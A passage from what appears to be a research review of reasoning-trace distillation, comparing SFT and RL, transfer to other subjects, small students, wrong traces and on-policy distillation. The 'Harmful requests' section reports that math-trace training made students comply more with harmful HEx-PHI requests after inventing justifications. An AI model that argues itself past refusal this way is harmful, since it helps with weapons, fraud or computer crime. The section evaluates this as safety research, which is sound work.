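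Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish responses within the token limit. Students trained for one pass over their data completed 24% of their responses within 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. This makes some of the apparent transfer less impressive. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo on mathematics alone for 6,400 updates, its GPQA score rose from 3.0% with one pass to 23.4% with 16, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The student in Ren and colleagues' experiment scored 59.9%, which is too high to be explained by finishing more responses and guessing the answers.

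Hou and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. They compared training once on eight different solutions to each question with training repeatedly on fewer of those solutions, using the same amount of computing. The students did worse as the number of different solutions fell. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because eight solutions to one question already repeat the question eight times. Most of Hou and colleagues' best data also came from a model closely related to the student, so its style was less unfamiliar. Repetition may matter most while a student is still learning to manage long traces, and new solutions may matter most after that.

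### What carries over from the traces

If a student improves at science by training on mathematics, it can't be learning much science. To find out what it does learn, Ren and colleagues changed the training data. One student trained on the same problems with the teacher's reasoning removed, leaving only the worked solution that follows it. Another trained on the same problems with solutions written by people, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. A third trained on traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

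| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

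Removing the traces eliminated most of the gains in mathematics, science and programming, but left the student slightly better at following instructions. The student kept more than half of its gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, perhaps because that test depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning.

The Countdown result is the best evidence that a problem-solving method can transfer to other subjects. The traces contain no algebra, geometry, physics or code, but they show a solver trying a combination, checking it and going back. Training on them alone raised the AIME score by 27 points and the GPQA score by 9. The traces also can't contain science questions leaked from the teacher, as ordinary training sets might.

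The base model must already have contained whatever the student used to answer the science questions, which fits the other models' results. Training on Countdown traces raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA Diamond by only 2 points, and InternLM2.5-20B, which was much weaker at mathematics to begin with, gained less than 1 point on AIME and on MATH-500. The training seems to help a model use knowledge it already has, so a model without enough of that knowledge gains little.

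Training on programming can also improve mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained a student on 20,480 programming traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B. It scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.1% for the student trained on mathematics. It also scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, so the programming traces raised the mathematics score almost 90% as much as mathematics traces did.

Training on the human solutions lowered the student's scores on every test in the table and cut its programming score by almost half. A researcher who used only this dataset would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. The human solutions differ from the teacher's in authorship, length and style as well as quality, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the scores.

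### A student too small to benefit

The traces that helped the 14-billion-parameter model so much did little for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After eight passes, its scores had fallen even in mathematics, from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500, as well as from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond. It did gain 12 points on MMLU-Pro, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative.

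The smaller student's GPQA responses averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so it must have failed to finish most of them. The larger student went through a similar phase after 20 updates but came out of it, which the smaller one never did. On one number theory problem, the smaller student found the right candidates early and then wrote dozens of times that it would check them.

Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two trained students gave to about 122,000 tokens from the training traces, to see what the smaller student had failed to learn. The larger student's probabilities were higher by the widest margin on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The smaller student had learned how to continue a calculation better than when to change approach. Boizard and colleagues also found that small students gained less from traces outside mathematics,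 and other researchers have tried giving such students different traces.

### Harmful requests

The same training made students more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested this with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 requests that a model should refuse, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and computer crime. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and an attack in the table is successful if the model fully complied. Self-rationalisation means that the model helped after producing its own justification, for example that the request was for educational purposes.

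| Qwen3-14B-Base | Successful attacks | Responses with self-rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After training on solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| After training on traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, and both students trained on the same problems and final solutions, so the traces must account for most of the increase. Attacks also succeeded much more often on Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B after those models were trained on traces.

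Ren and colleagues suggest that the student had learned from mathematics traces to persist and look for a way round obstacles, and that it treated refusal as another obstacle. The base model usually refused in a sentence or two, whereas the trained student often noted that a request was dangerous or illegal, found a reason to continue and then gave the details with warnings. Across checkpoints of the student trained on traces, the rate of this self-rationalisation correlated at 0.98 with the rate of successful attacks.

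That correlation is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. A program counted a response as self-rationalising if it found more than two phrases of certain kinds, including legal and ethical caveats, so longer responses were more likely to be counted. The rise in successful attacks is a more secure finding because it doesn't depend on this program.

All three were base models, so they had no safety training to lose. The change could be larger or smaller in a model that has had such training. In either case, the Frontier Model Forum's worry that distillation passes on abilities without safeguards applies even to a student trained only on verified mathematics. A developer would have to test for the problem separately, since it doesn't show up in the student's other scores.

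### Matching the number of solutions

Hou and colleagues asked whether SFT had performed worse than RL in earlier comparisons because it used less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on about 17,400 mathematics questions, with eight rollouts for each. They also trained fresh copies of the base model by SFT on one correct solution per question. The solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained model, or a mixture of the two.

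They tested these models on five mathematics benchmarks and on twelve others that cover areas such as science, planning, flight booking and answering questions in Chinese. The table gives average scores and the MMLU-Pro score. The average in the last column excludes MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | MMLU-Pro | Other subjects without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
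|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 | 21.3 | 44.5 |

All four trained models were about equally good at mathematics, but RL led by 4 to 9 points on the full set of other subjects. This is the familiar pattern of RL generalising better.

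Hou and colleagues then trained SFT on the same number of correct and incorrect solutions per question as the RL run had used, about 39,600 correct and 98,600 incorrect in total. SFT on the RL model's solutions now scored 43.7 on the other subjects, compared with 43.8 for RL. SFT on a mixture of 90% RL-model solutions and 10% Qwen3-14B solutions scored 44.4.

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. SFT's lead of 0.6 points could easily be chance, because it is about the size of its standard error and they trained each model only once. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3 and RL scored 42.5. An even mixture did best, at 42.6, but its lead over RL is also too small to be conclusive. The experiments support the claim that SFT can match RL, but they don't show that SFT surpasses RL or that any particular mixture is best.

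Even the tie is of limited use to a developer, because the best data came from a model already trained with RL, and someone who has that model doesn't need to train a copy of it. Training on 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B is closer to ordinary trace distillation, and SFT on them scored only 36.7. But that was an odd test of distillation, because Hou and colleagues chose the data so that 71% of the stronger model's solutions were wrong too. A developer with a verifier would have discarded the wrong ones.

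Adding the wrong solutions to the 39,600 correct ones improved the students' scores outside mathematics. One language model judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% of a sample of the wrong solutions, and another did so in 91%. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones, the average score changed only from 43.7 to 43.4. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one student only on traces with wrong answers and another only on traces with correct ones. After 16 passes through the data, the first scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and the second 37.3%. They suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems, which would offset the mistakes.

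Hou and colleagues argue that more data helps because it covers rare methods, which is the idea behind their theorem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it found 138 methods. One solution per question from the RL model covered 101 of them, and eight per question covered 132. In a separate test, they left solutions that used rare methods out of the training data. The number of MMLU-Pro questions that the student answered correctly with such methods fell from 108 to 40.

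Removing the solutions therefore changed how the student worked. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if Hou and colleagues used them all, the difference of 68 correct answers comes to about half a percentage point. Rare methods of this kind can account for only a small part of the improvement on that test.

### Scores far below guessing

The student trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+. A student that had forgotten everything would still score about 10% on MMLU-Pro by guessing among the ten options, so this one must usually have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

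A mismatch in answer format is a likely cause of these scores, though Hou and colleagues don't explain them. According to their appendix, the training questions asked for the final answer in a typeset box, whereas the tests used the evaluation program's default format. A student that still boxed its answers would get no credit if the program expected another format. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the MMLU-Pro questions asked for a boxed letter, and their student scored 74.4%. That student was larger and had a better base model, but those differences can't explain why Hou and colleagues' student scored so far below chance. Answers cut off by a length limit would also get no credit, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two causes.

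The two tests strongly affect the conclusion. Without them, RL's lead over the student trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.0, and the 70/30 mixture, with only one solution per question, comes within 0.2 points of RL. Format may also explain part of the benefit of more data. Raising the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level would alone account for 3.7 of the 5 points that the average gained with the larger set of the RL model's solutions.

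Almost 90% of RL's improvement outside mathematics came from four tests on which the base model had scored 23% or less: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, ACPBench and BIG-Bench Hard. On the other eight, RL raised the average from 42.6 to 44.3. It is also unclear whether RL taught the model to reason better about planning and general knowledge, or mainly to finish with an answer in a form that the program accepted.

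### Why the studies disagree

Training length explains part of the disagreement between Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, who used the same base model and teacher. Huan and colleagues' student was trained for one and a half passes over its traces and lost 27 points on IFEval. Ren and colleagues' student had lost 10 points after one pass but recovered them by the eighth.

Training length can't explain the results on HaluEval. Ren and colleagues' student rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after a single pass, while Huan and colleagues' student fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after slightly more training. A score of 2.3% is again far below guessing, so the program must have failed to read most of the answers. The two groups' scores for the untrained base model also differ by 19 points, so they can't have run the test in the same way.

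The programming results are harder to explain. Huan and colleagues' student lost 8 points on LiveCodeBench, while Ren and colleagues' student had already gained 5 after one pass. A tighter limit on response length could explain the difference, since students at that stage of training wrote about 19,000 tokens per programming problem. Differences in the training questions could also matter.

The amount of data matters mainly for the comparison with RL. Hou and colleagues trained the students that saw one solution per question for a single pass at the lower learning rate, and Ren and colleagues' student also did worst under those conditions. Hou and colleagues' base model was smaller and older, so one would expect less transfer from it anyway.

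These experiments refute the claim that students improve only on the kind of problem they trained on, at least for capable base models and long enough training. They don't settle whether RL generalises better than SFT. Ren and colleagues ran RL on their own questions for the same number of updates as SFT, and it scored lower on all five reasoning tests, with 51.2% on GPQA Diamond. But their RL model reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Huan and colleagues' RL model, built on the same base, reached 55.7%, so Ren and colleagues' RL run was probably poor. Comparing the better run from each group, Ren and colleagues' student, trained on traces for eight passes, leads Huan and colleagues' RL model by about 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 14 on LiveCodeBench, and is 1 point behind on IFEval. The groups used different training questions, and their scores for the base model differed by up to 8 points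 on these tests, so only the LiveCodeBench lead is clearly larger than the difference in scoring.

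## Experiments on which traces teach which students

Ren and colleagues' student model improved greatly after training on a teacher's traces and got worse after training on human solutions to the same problems, so the text of a solution matters as well as the problem it solves. Other researchers have kept the problems fixed and changed the teacher, the student or the trace. Their experiments also test a suspicion dating from 2023 that students copy only the form of a teacher's reasoning. If that were true, a student would learn as much from nonsense as from a sound argument in the same style.

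### Long and short traces for small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. One experiment compared long, reflective traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other compared ordinary solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Each comparison used only problems that both its teachers had solved. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

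| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

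Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learn better from shorter traces and smaller teachers. Their scores support the claim about length better than the claim about teachers, since both 3B students did slightly better with the larger 72B teacher. Even the gaps for length depend partly on a few questions. The Qwen 3B student solved three of the 30 AIME problems after training on short traces and one after training on long ones, which accounts for about 40% of the gap between its average scores.

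The test settings also favoured short traces, because the students always wrote their most likely token and had to finish within 16,000 tokens.

The student's earlier training mattered as well as its size. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap between long and short traces than a general model of the same size, and base models had larger gaps than Instruct models. A student already trained in the subject can apparently learn more from a difficult trace, so 3 billion parameters is at best a rough boundary.

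### Recovery with more data

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, asked whether small students simply needed more long traces. They trained nine Instruct models on 8,000 to 220,000 verified mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. This time the students sampled their answers with some randomness, because always taking the most likely token had caused too much repetition.

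With 8,000 traces, accuracy dropped in every model family. Google's Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even the 14B Qwen model fell from 50% to 45%. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5B Qwen model needed 32,000 traces to slightly exceed its starting score. The two weakest students were still below their starting scores after 220,000 traces, with the 0.5B Qwen model down from 14% to 11% and Gemma from 24% to 15%.

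Luo and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset, so larger datasets also gave the model more updates. Ren and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery when they trained repeatedly on one set of traces, which suggests that much of the recovery in Luo and colleagues' results came from longer training rather than new problems.

The students learned the style of long reasoning well before they could use it. Before training, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' responses to MATH-500 contained any reflection. After training on 8,000 traces, about 75% did. For the 1.5B and 3B models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

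To test whether the extra length caused mistakes, Luo and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge or choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Students at this stage restated equations, wrote "wait" repeatedly and kept making the same kinds of mistake. Luo and colleagues conclude that longer responses give errors more chances to accumulate, much as in Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Mistakes could also cause the extra length, since a student that makes more of them has more to recheck. With more training data, responses became both shorter and more accurate, which fits either explanation.

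### Choosing a teacher

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments and found that distillation had lowered most of the Qwen students' scores. The original comparison therefore mostly shows which data lowered scores less. It also left out every problem that only the stronger teacher could solve, and it included students larger than the 3B teacher, which there would be no reason to train if the goal were to save money.

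Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where distillation could help more. They chose the 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average when both had a few worked examples in the prompt. The data from each teacher covered every training problem it could solve. The researchers counted a task as evidence for a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest student sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as student size increased.

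| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation reliably helped | Tasks that also showed a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14B and 72B | 11 | 8 |
| Short traces and long traces | 10 | 2 |

They conclude that the capacity gap exists but doesn't consistently dominate. A smaller teacher still suited the smallest students on eight of the eleven tasks, while long traces rarely harmed them. This reverses the pattern in mathematics, where trace length mattered more than teacher size. Each task had only about 100 test questions and most experiments ran once, so the result for any single task could easily be wrong.

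The clearest practical result is that, on two tasks where one teacher was much stronger than the other, the stronger teacher's students did as well as or better than the weaker teacher's at every student size. The tasks were sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, and the stronger teacher's students were helped by up to 1.8 times as many examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the untrained student, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the difference between candidates is large.

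They also suggest the 30-point gap as a quick way to predict whether distillation will help. Distillation didn't reliably help on three more tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points, and none of the mathematics tests had a gap as large as 30. The threshold comes from Instruct models on one benchmark. It probably shouldn't discourage anyone from training a base model, since the students that gained most in Ren and colleagues' experiments were base models learning mathematics.

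### Reverse speculative decoding

A developer can also make one teacher's text easier for a particular student, instead of choosing between teachers. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) proposes a method for this called reverse speculative decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, which speeds up the large model. In the reverse version, the large model drafts the tokens of a training trace and the small one checks them.

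1. The teacher and the student each compute probabilities for the next token, given the problem and the text so far.
2. The program draws a token from the teacher's probabilities.
3. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, the program keeps it.
4. Otherwise the program throws it away and draws a token from the student's own probabilities.
5. The program adds the token to the text and starts again from step 1, until the solution ends.

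The program replaces a word the teacher proposes when the student gives it a probability below a threshold. For example, if the teacher proposes "alternatively" in the middle of a calculation and the student gives that word a probability of 0.4%, the program substitutes the student's own continuation, and the teacher carries on from there. This removes the teacher's choices that would otherwise contribute most to the training loss. The program makes up to 16 attempts at each problem and keeps one with the right answer.

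Kim, Seo and Lee tested this with a 7B Qwen teacher, Qwen3-0.6B as the student and 1,000 hard problems. The teacher solved 234 of the problems on its own, and the combined procedure solved 180 of those. For the rest, the student trained on only the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The table gives the student's average score across GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Training traces | Average score, % | Share of tokens the student gave under 1% |
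|---|---|---|
| None | 25.95 | |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 20.64 | 6.70% |
| The 7B teacher's | 20.34 | 2.98% |
| The student's own correct attempts | 25.80 | 0.00% |
| Combined, 10% threshold | 26.41 | 0.06% |
| Combined, 1% threshold | 27.21 | 0.09% |
| Combined, 0.3% threshold | 24.45 | 2.02% |

At the 1% threshold, the program replaced only about one token in 156, yet the student avoided the loss of more than 5 points that ordinary traces caused. This is good evidence that the method prevents damage. The 1.3-point gain over the untrained student is much less certain. It includes 2 points on GPQA, where the final score of 26.8% is barely above guessing, and four more problems solved out of 500 on MATH-500.

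More than half of the damage from DeepSeek-R1's traces also occurred on GPQA. The student's score there fell to 12.9%, about half of what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to produce an answer. The method may therefore help largely by preserving the student's tendency to finish in time.

Qwen3-1.7B improved when trained on traces it had helped write, but a 1B Llama model barely improved. Traces made for one student did not help others, even larger models from the same family. Three rounds of the procedure on the same student made that student substantially worse. The method also requires control over the teacher at every token, so a developer who can see only a closed model's finished text cannot use it.

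### Two strong teachers on the same problems

Kim, Seo and Lee's results suggest that a student learns best from text to which it already assigns fairly high probability. For larger students, this criterion is a poor way to choose a teacher. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of DeepSeek-R1) and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions and trained four base models on each teacher's set. The table shows average scores, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

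| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528's traces | gpt-oss-120b's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

The two teachers are about equally strong, so their own test scores would not have predicted this result, and the training loss would have predicted the opposite. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on DeepSeek's traces and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. This means the students typically gave the next token a probability of 74% to 82% with DeepSeek's traces and about 55% with gpt-oss's.

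Li, Xi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's traces contained more routine tokens, such as the digits of an easy sum, which pulled the average loss down. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus", the losses after training were much closer, at 1.5 for DeepSeek's traces and 1.8 for gpt-oss's. A trace can therefore have a low average loss because it contains many routine tokens.

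Longer training didn't close the gap between the students. Raising the limit on response length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens increased the score of the 7B student trained on DeepSeek's traces from 49.5% to 54.9%, but the gpt-oss student still scored higher.

To explain the gap, Li, Xi and colleagues had a language model label each step of the traces. A third of DeepSeek's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek immediately followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. The students inherited this difference. Those trained on DeepSeek's traces often jumped between ideas without working any of them out, and sometimes returned to one they had already abandoned.

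The researchers tested the explanation by filtering DeepSeek's traces for words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". The table shows Qwen3-8B's average, in percent, after training on different parts of the set.

| DeepSeek traces used | Qwen3-8B's average |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4 |
| The half with the fewest branching words | 59.6 |
| The half with the most branching words | 56.2 |
| All but the longest fifth | 54.5 |

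Training on the half of the data with less branching worked better than training on all of it. Removing the longest traces made the student worse, so shorter traces alone don't explain the benefit. But the best filter closed only 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap between the teachers. Either counting words is a crude way to detect branching, or gpt-oss's traces have other advantages. This study also tested generalisation only on other mathematics tests, so the results don't show which teacher is better for transfer to other subjects.

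A blog post, *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt*, describes a similar mismatch between loss and learning on a much smaller scale. One teacher model solved 1,700 GSM8K problems in several styles. Training on a rigid style, with every fact and calculation on its own labelled line, gave a very low training loss but left a 0.5B student's score unchanged at 33.3%. Plain solutions raised the score to 49.7%. Solutions that restated the problem and checked the result did slightly worse than plain ones at 0.5B (47.3%) and slightly better at 3B (87.7% against 85.3%). These are single runs, so only the failure of the labelled style is large enough to take seriously.

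### Traces with wrong answers

The usual pipeline discards every trace with a wrong final answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained students only on these traces and compared them with students trained on correct traces or on human solutions. The teacher, Gemma 2 27B, writes fairly short solutions. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises. Countdown has no human solutions. Scores are in percent.

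| Test | Student | Human solutions | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | | 38 | 21 |

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why training on wrong traces can work better than training on correct human solutions. One is that model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself. They had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything, and this raised a 9B student's score on MATH-500 from 30% to 37%. It is unclear whether familiarity caused the gain, because the paraphrases were only about 3% less surprising to the model by their measure. The teacher may also have made some steps easier to follow.

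The other reason is that a trace with a wrong final answer can be mostly right. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model calculates a driver's average speed. The model misreads the scale of a graph, taking each unit as 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly adds up the distances, divides by five hours and checks its work, but because of the misreading it answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A trace with a correct final answer can also contain bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of Gemma's correct-answer traces by hand and found four fundamentally flawed, including one that counted the same course choices twice and still reached the right total.

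Tian and colleagues claim that training on wrong traces leads to better generalisation than training on correct ones. They trained five students on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B. With either kind of trace, the 7B student averaged about 53.5% in mathematics. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it averaged 66.2% after training on wrong traces and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Across all five students, the advantage of wrong traces on those tests averaged 12 points.

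However, most of those traces may not have been wrong. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the 3,660 mathematics traces by type of error, it attributed 2,599 (71%) to a faulty reference answer or to a checking program that misread a correct answer. The experiment therefore largely compares answers that the program could match with answers that it couldn't. A student trained on the second group may have seen a wider range of answer formats, which would help on tests that use different formats.

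Tian and colleagues also trained students on traces for MMLU questions, where Gemini judged the evaluation to be at fault in only 23% of cases. With these traces, the advantage of wrong traces outside the training subject shrank to about 2 points in mathematics and 1 point on tests of planning and medicine. Wrong rollouts also helped Hou and colleagues' students, and most of the steps in those rollouts were sound. The evidence supports keeping some wrong traces, especially for hard problems, but not preferring them to correct ones.

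### Whether students copy only form

Some of these findings suggest that students copy the form of the traces. Luo and colleagues' students began to reflect in most of their responses while their accuracy was falling. Li, Yue and colleagues found that training on long traces mainly shifted the ranking of stylistic words, such as "wait" and "but". Both results come from early or brief training. Luo and colleagues' larger students later solved far more problems than before, which a change of style alone would not explain.

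*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* reports that the structure of a long trace is critical to learning, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Training on incorrect samples or removing typical reasoning words made little difference. Some take this as evidence that students merely imitate, but the structure includes backtracking and checking one's own work, so the result is also consistent with students learning a useful procedure for when to do these things.

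*Beyond Semantics* (2025) studied small models trained from scratch on the step-by-step output of a formal solver. Models trained on corrupted traces, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem, performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on out-of-domain problems. The models trained on correct traces often reached the right solution through invalid steps. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that researchers are too quick to assume that a sound-looking trace produced the answer that follows it.

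Pretrained students behaved differently when Chandra and colleagues trained them on nonsense. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct traces in different proportions. The table gives the 2B student's accuracy on MATH-500 and its loss at the start of training, which measures how unfamiliar the text was to the student.

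| Training traces | Accuracy, % | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Wrong answers from honest attempts | 19 | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

All six sets were about equally familiar to the student and came from the same teacher, yet accuracy fell steadily as the share of nonsense rose. At 100% nonsense, the student scored below the 12% it had achieved before training without worked examples. The steps must be mostly responsible for the drop, because training on honest attempts with wrong final answers still gave 19%. This student therefore learned from the content of the steps as well as their form. Corruption may have done so little harm to the models in *Beyond Semantics* because they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics or language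 for false steps to disturb.

Results on Countdown support the same conclusion. The correct and wrong traces came from the same teacher in the same style, and Chandra and colleagues excluded wrong traces that broke the game's rules. Students trained on the correct traces still scored about twice as high as those trained on the wrong ones.

Li, Xi and colleagues also tested the dependence on content by deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace and retraining the students. Students trained on gpt-oss's traces got clearly worse, whereas those trained on DeepSeek's barely changed and sometimes improved. Deleting a tenth of the steps should make little difference to students that learn only a style, so the students trained on gpt-oss's traces were evidently learning from how one step led to the next.

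The inherited branching is harder to classify because the same kind of training taught some students a habit of writing "alternatively" without following anything up, and others a method of finishing a deduction before changing course. Nearly all of these experiments tested students on the kind of problem they had trained on, so they can show that a student learned a working procedure. Ren and colleagues' Countdown result remains more direct evidence that such a procedure carries over to another subject.

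## Tests of proposed remedies

If a student model does badly outside its training subject, or a developer can't get a strong teacher's traces, the developer can change the training method instead of looking for better traces. On-policy distillation is meant to improve generalisation, but it requires more access to the teacher than trace distillation does. Self-distillation, RL and learning from a weaker teacher can all work without a stronger model.

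### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token of it. For a question x and a response y written by the student, the score of the token at position t is

sₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that position, the score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. It reaches its maximum of zero when the two models' probabilities match.

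Suppose the question is 4 + 3 × 5. A teacher's trace might read "3 × 5 = 15, and 4 + 15 = 19", and SFT on it would make the student more likely to multiply first. But the student sometimes starts with 4 + 3 = 7. The teacher hardly ever does this, so its traces contain no example of what to do next. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempt, including this mistake. The probabilities in the table are invented.

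| Token the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4", starting the wrong step | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| "7", completing 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "Wait", straight after the 7 | 0.02 | 0.30 | +2.7 |

The "7" receives no penalty because the teacher would also write it after "4 + 3 =". The teacher penalises the token that began the wrong step and gives a positive score for stopping to check. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a real example, in which a student counted ice cubes in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

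Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced the general method, building on DAgger. On GSM8K, it improved their student models 1.9 times as much, on average, as earlier kinds of distillation did. In a separate experiment, they trained on 62 language tasks and reported gains on tests outside that set of 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1 point on MMLU. The teacher had led the student by about 10 and 17 points on those tests, respectively, so the training closed little of the gap.

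The method became popular with reasoning models mainly because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report, with scores in percent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on teacher-written text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

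Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 published traces, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million traces and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%. The higher figure includes the compute used to generate the traces, but neither includes the compute used to train the teacher. The estimate also extrapolates a trend well beyond the data.

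On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it is rarely possible with a closed model. The student must also be reasonably capable at the start, because the teacher can only reward useful steps that the student writes. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both trained the student with SFT first.

### Teachers that share the student's origin

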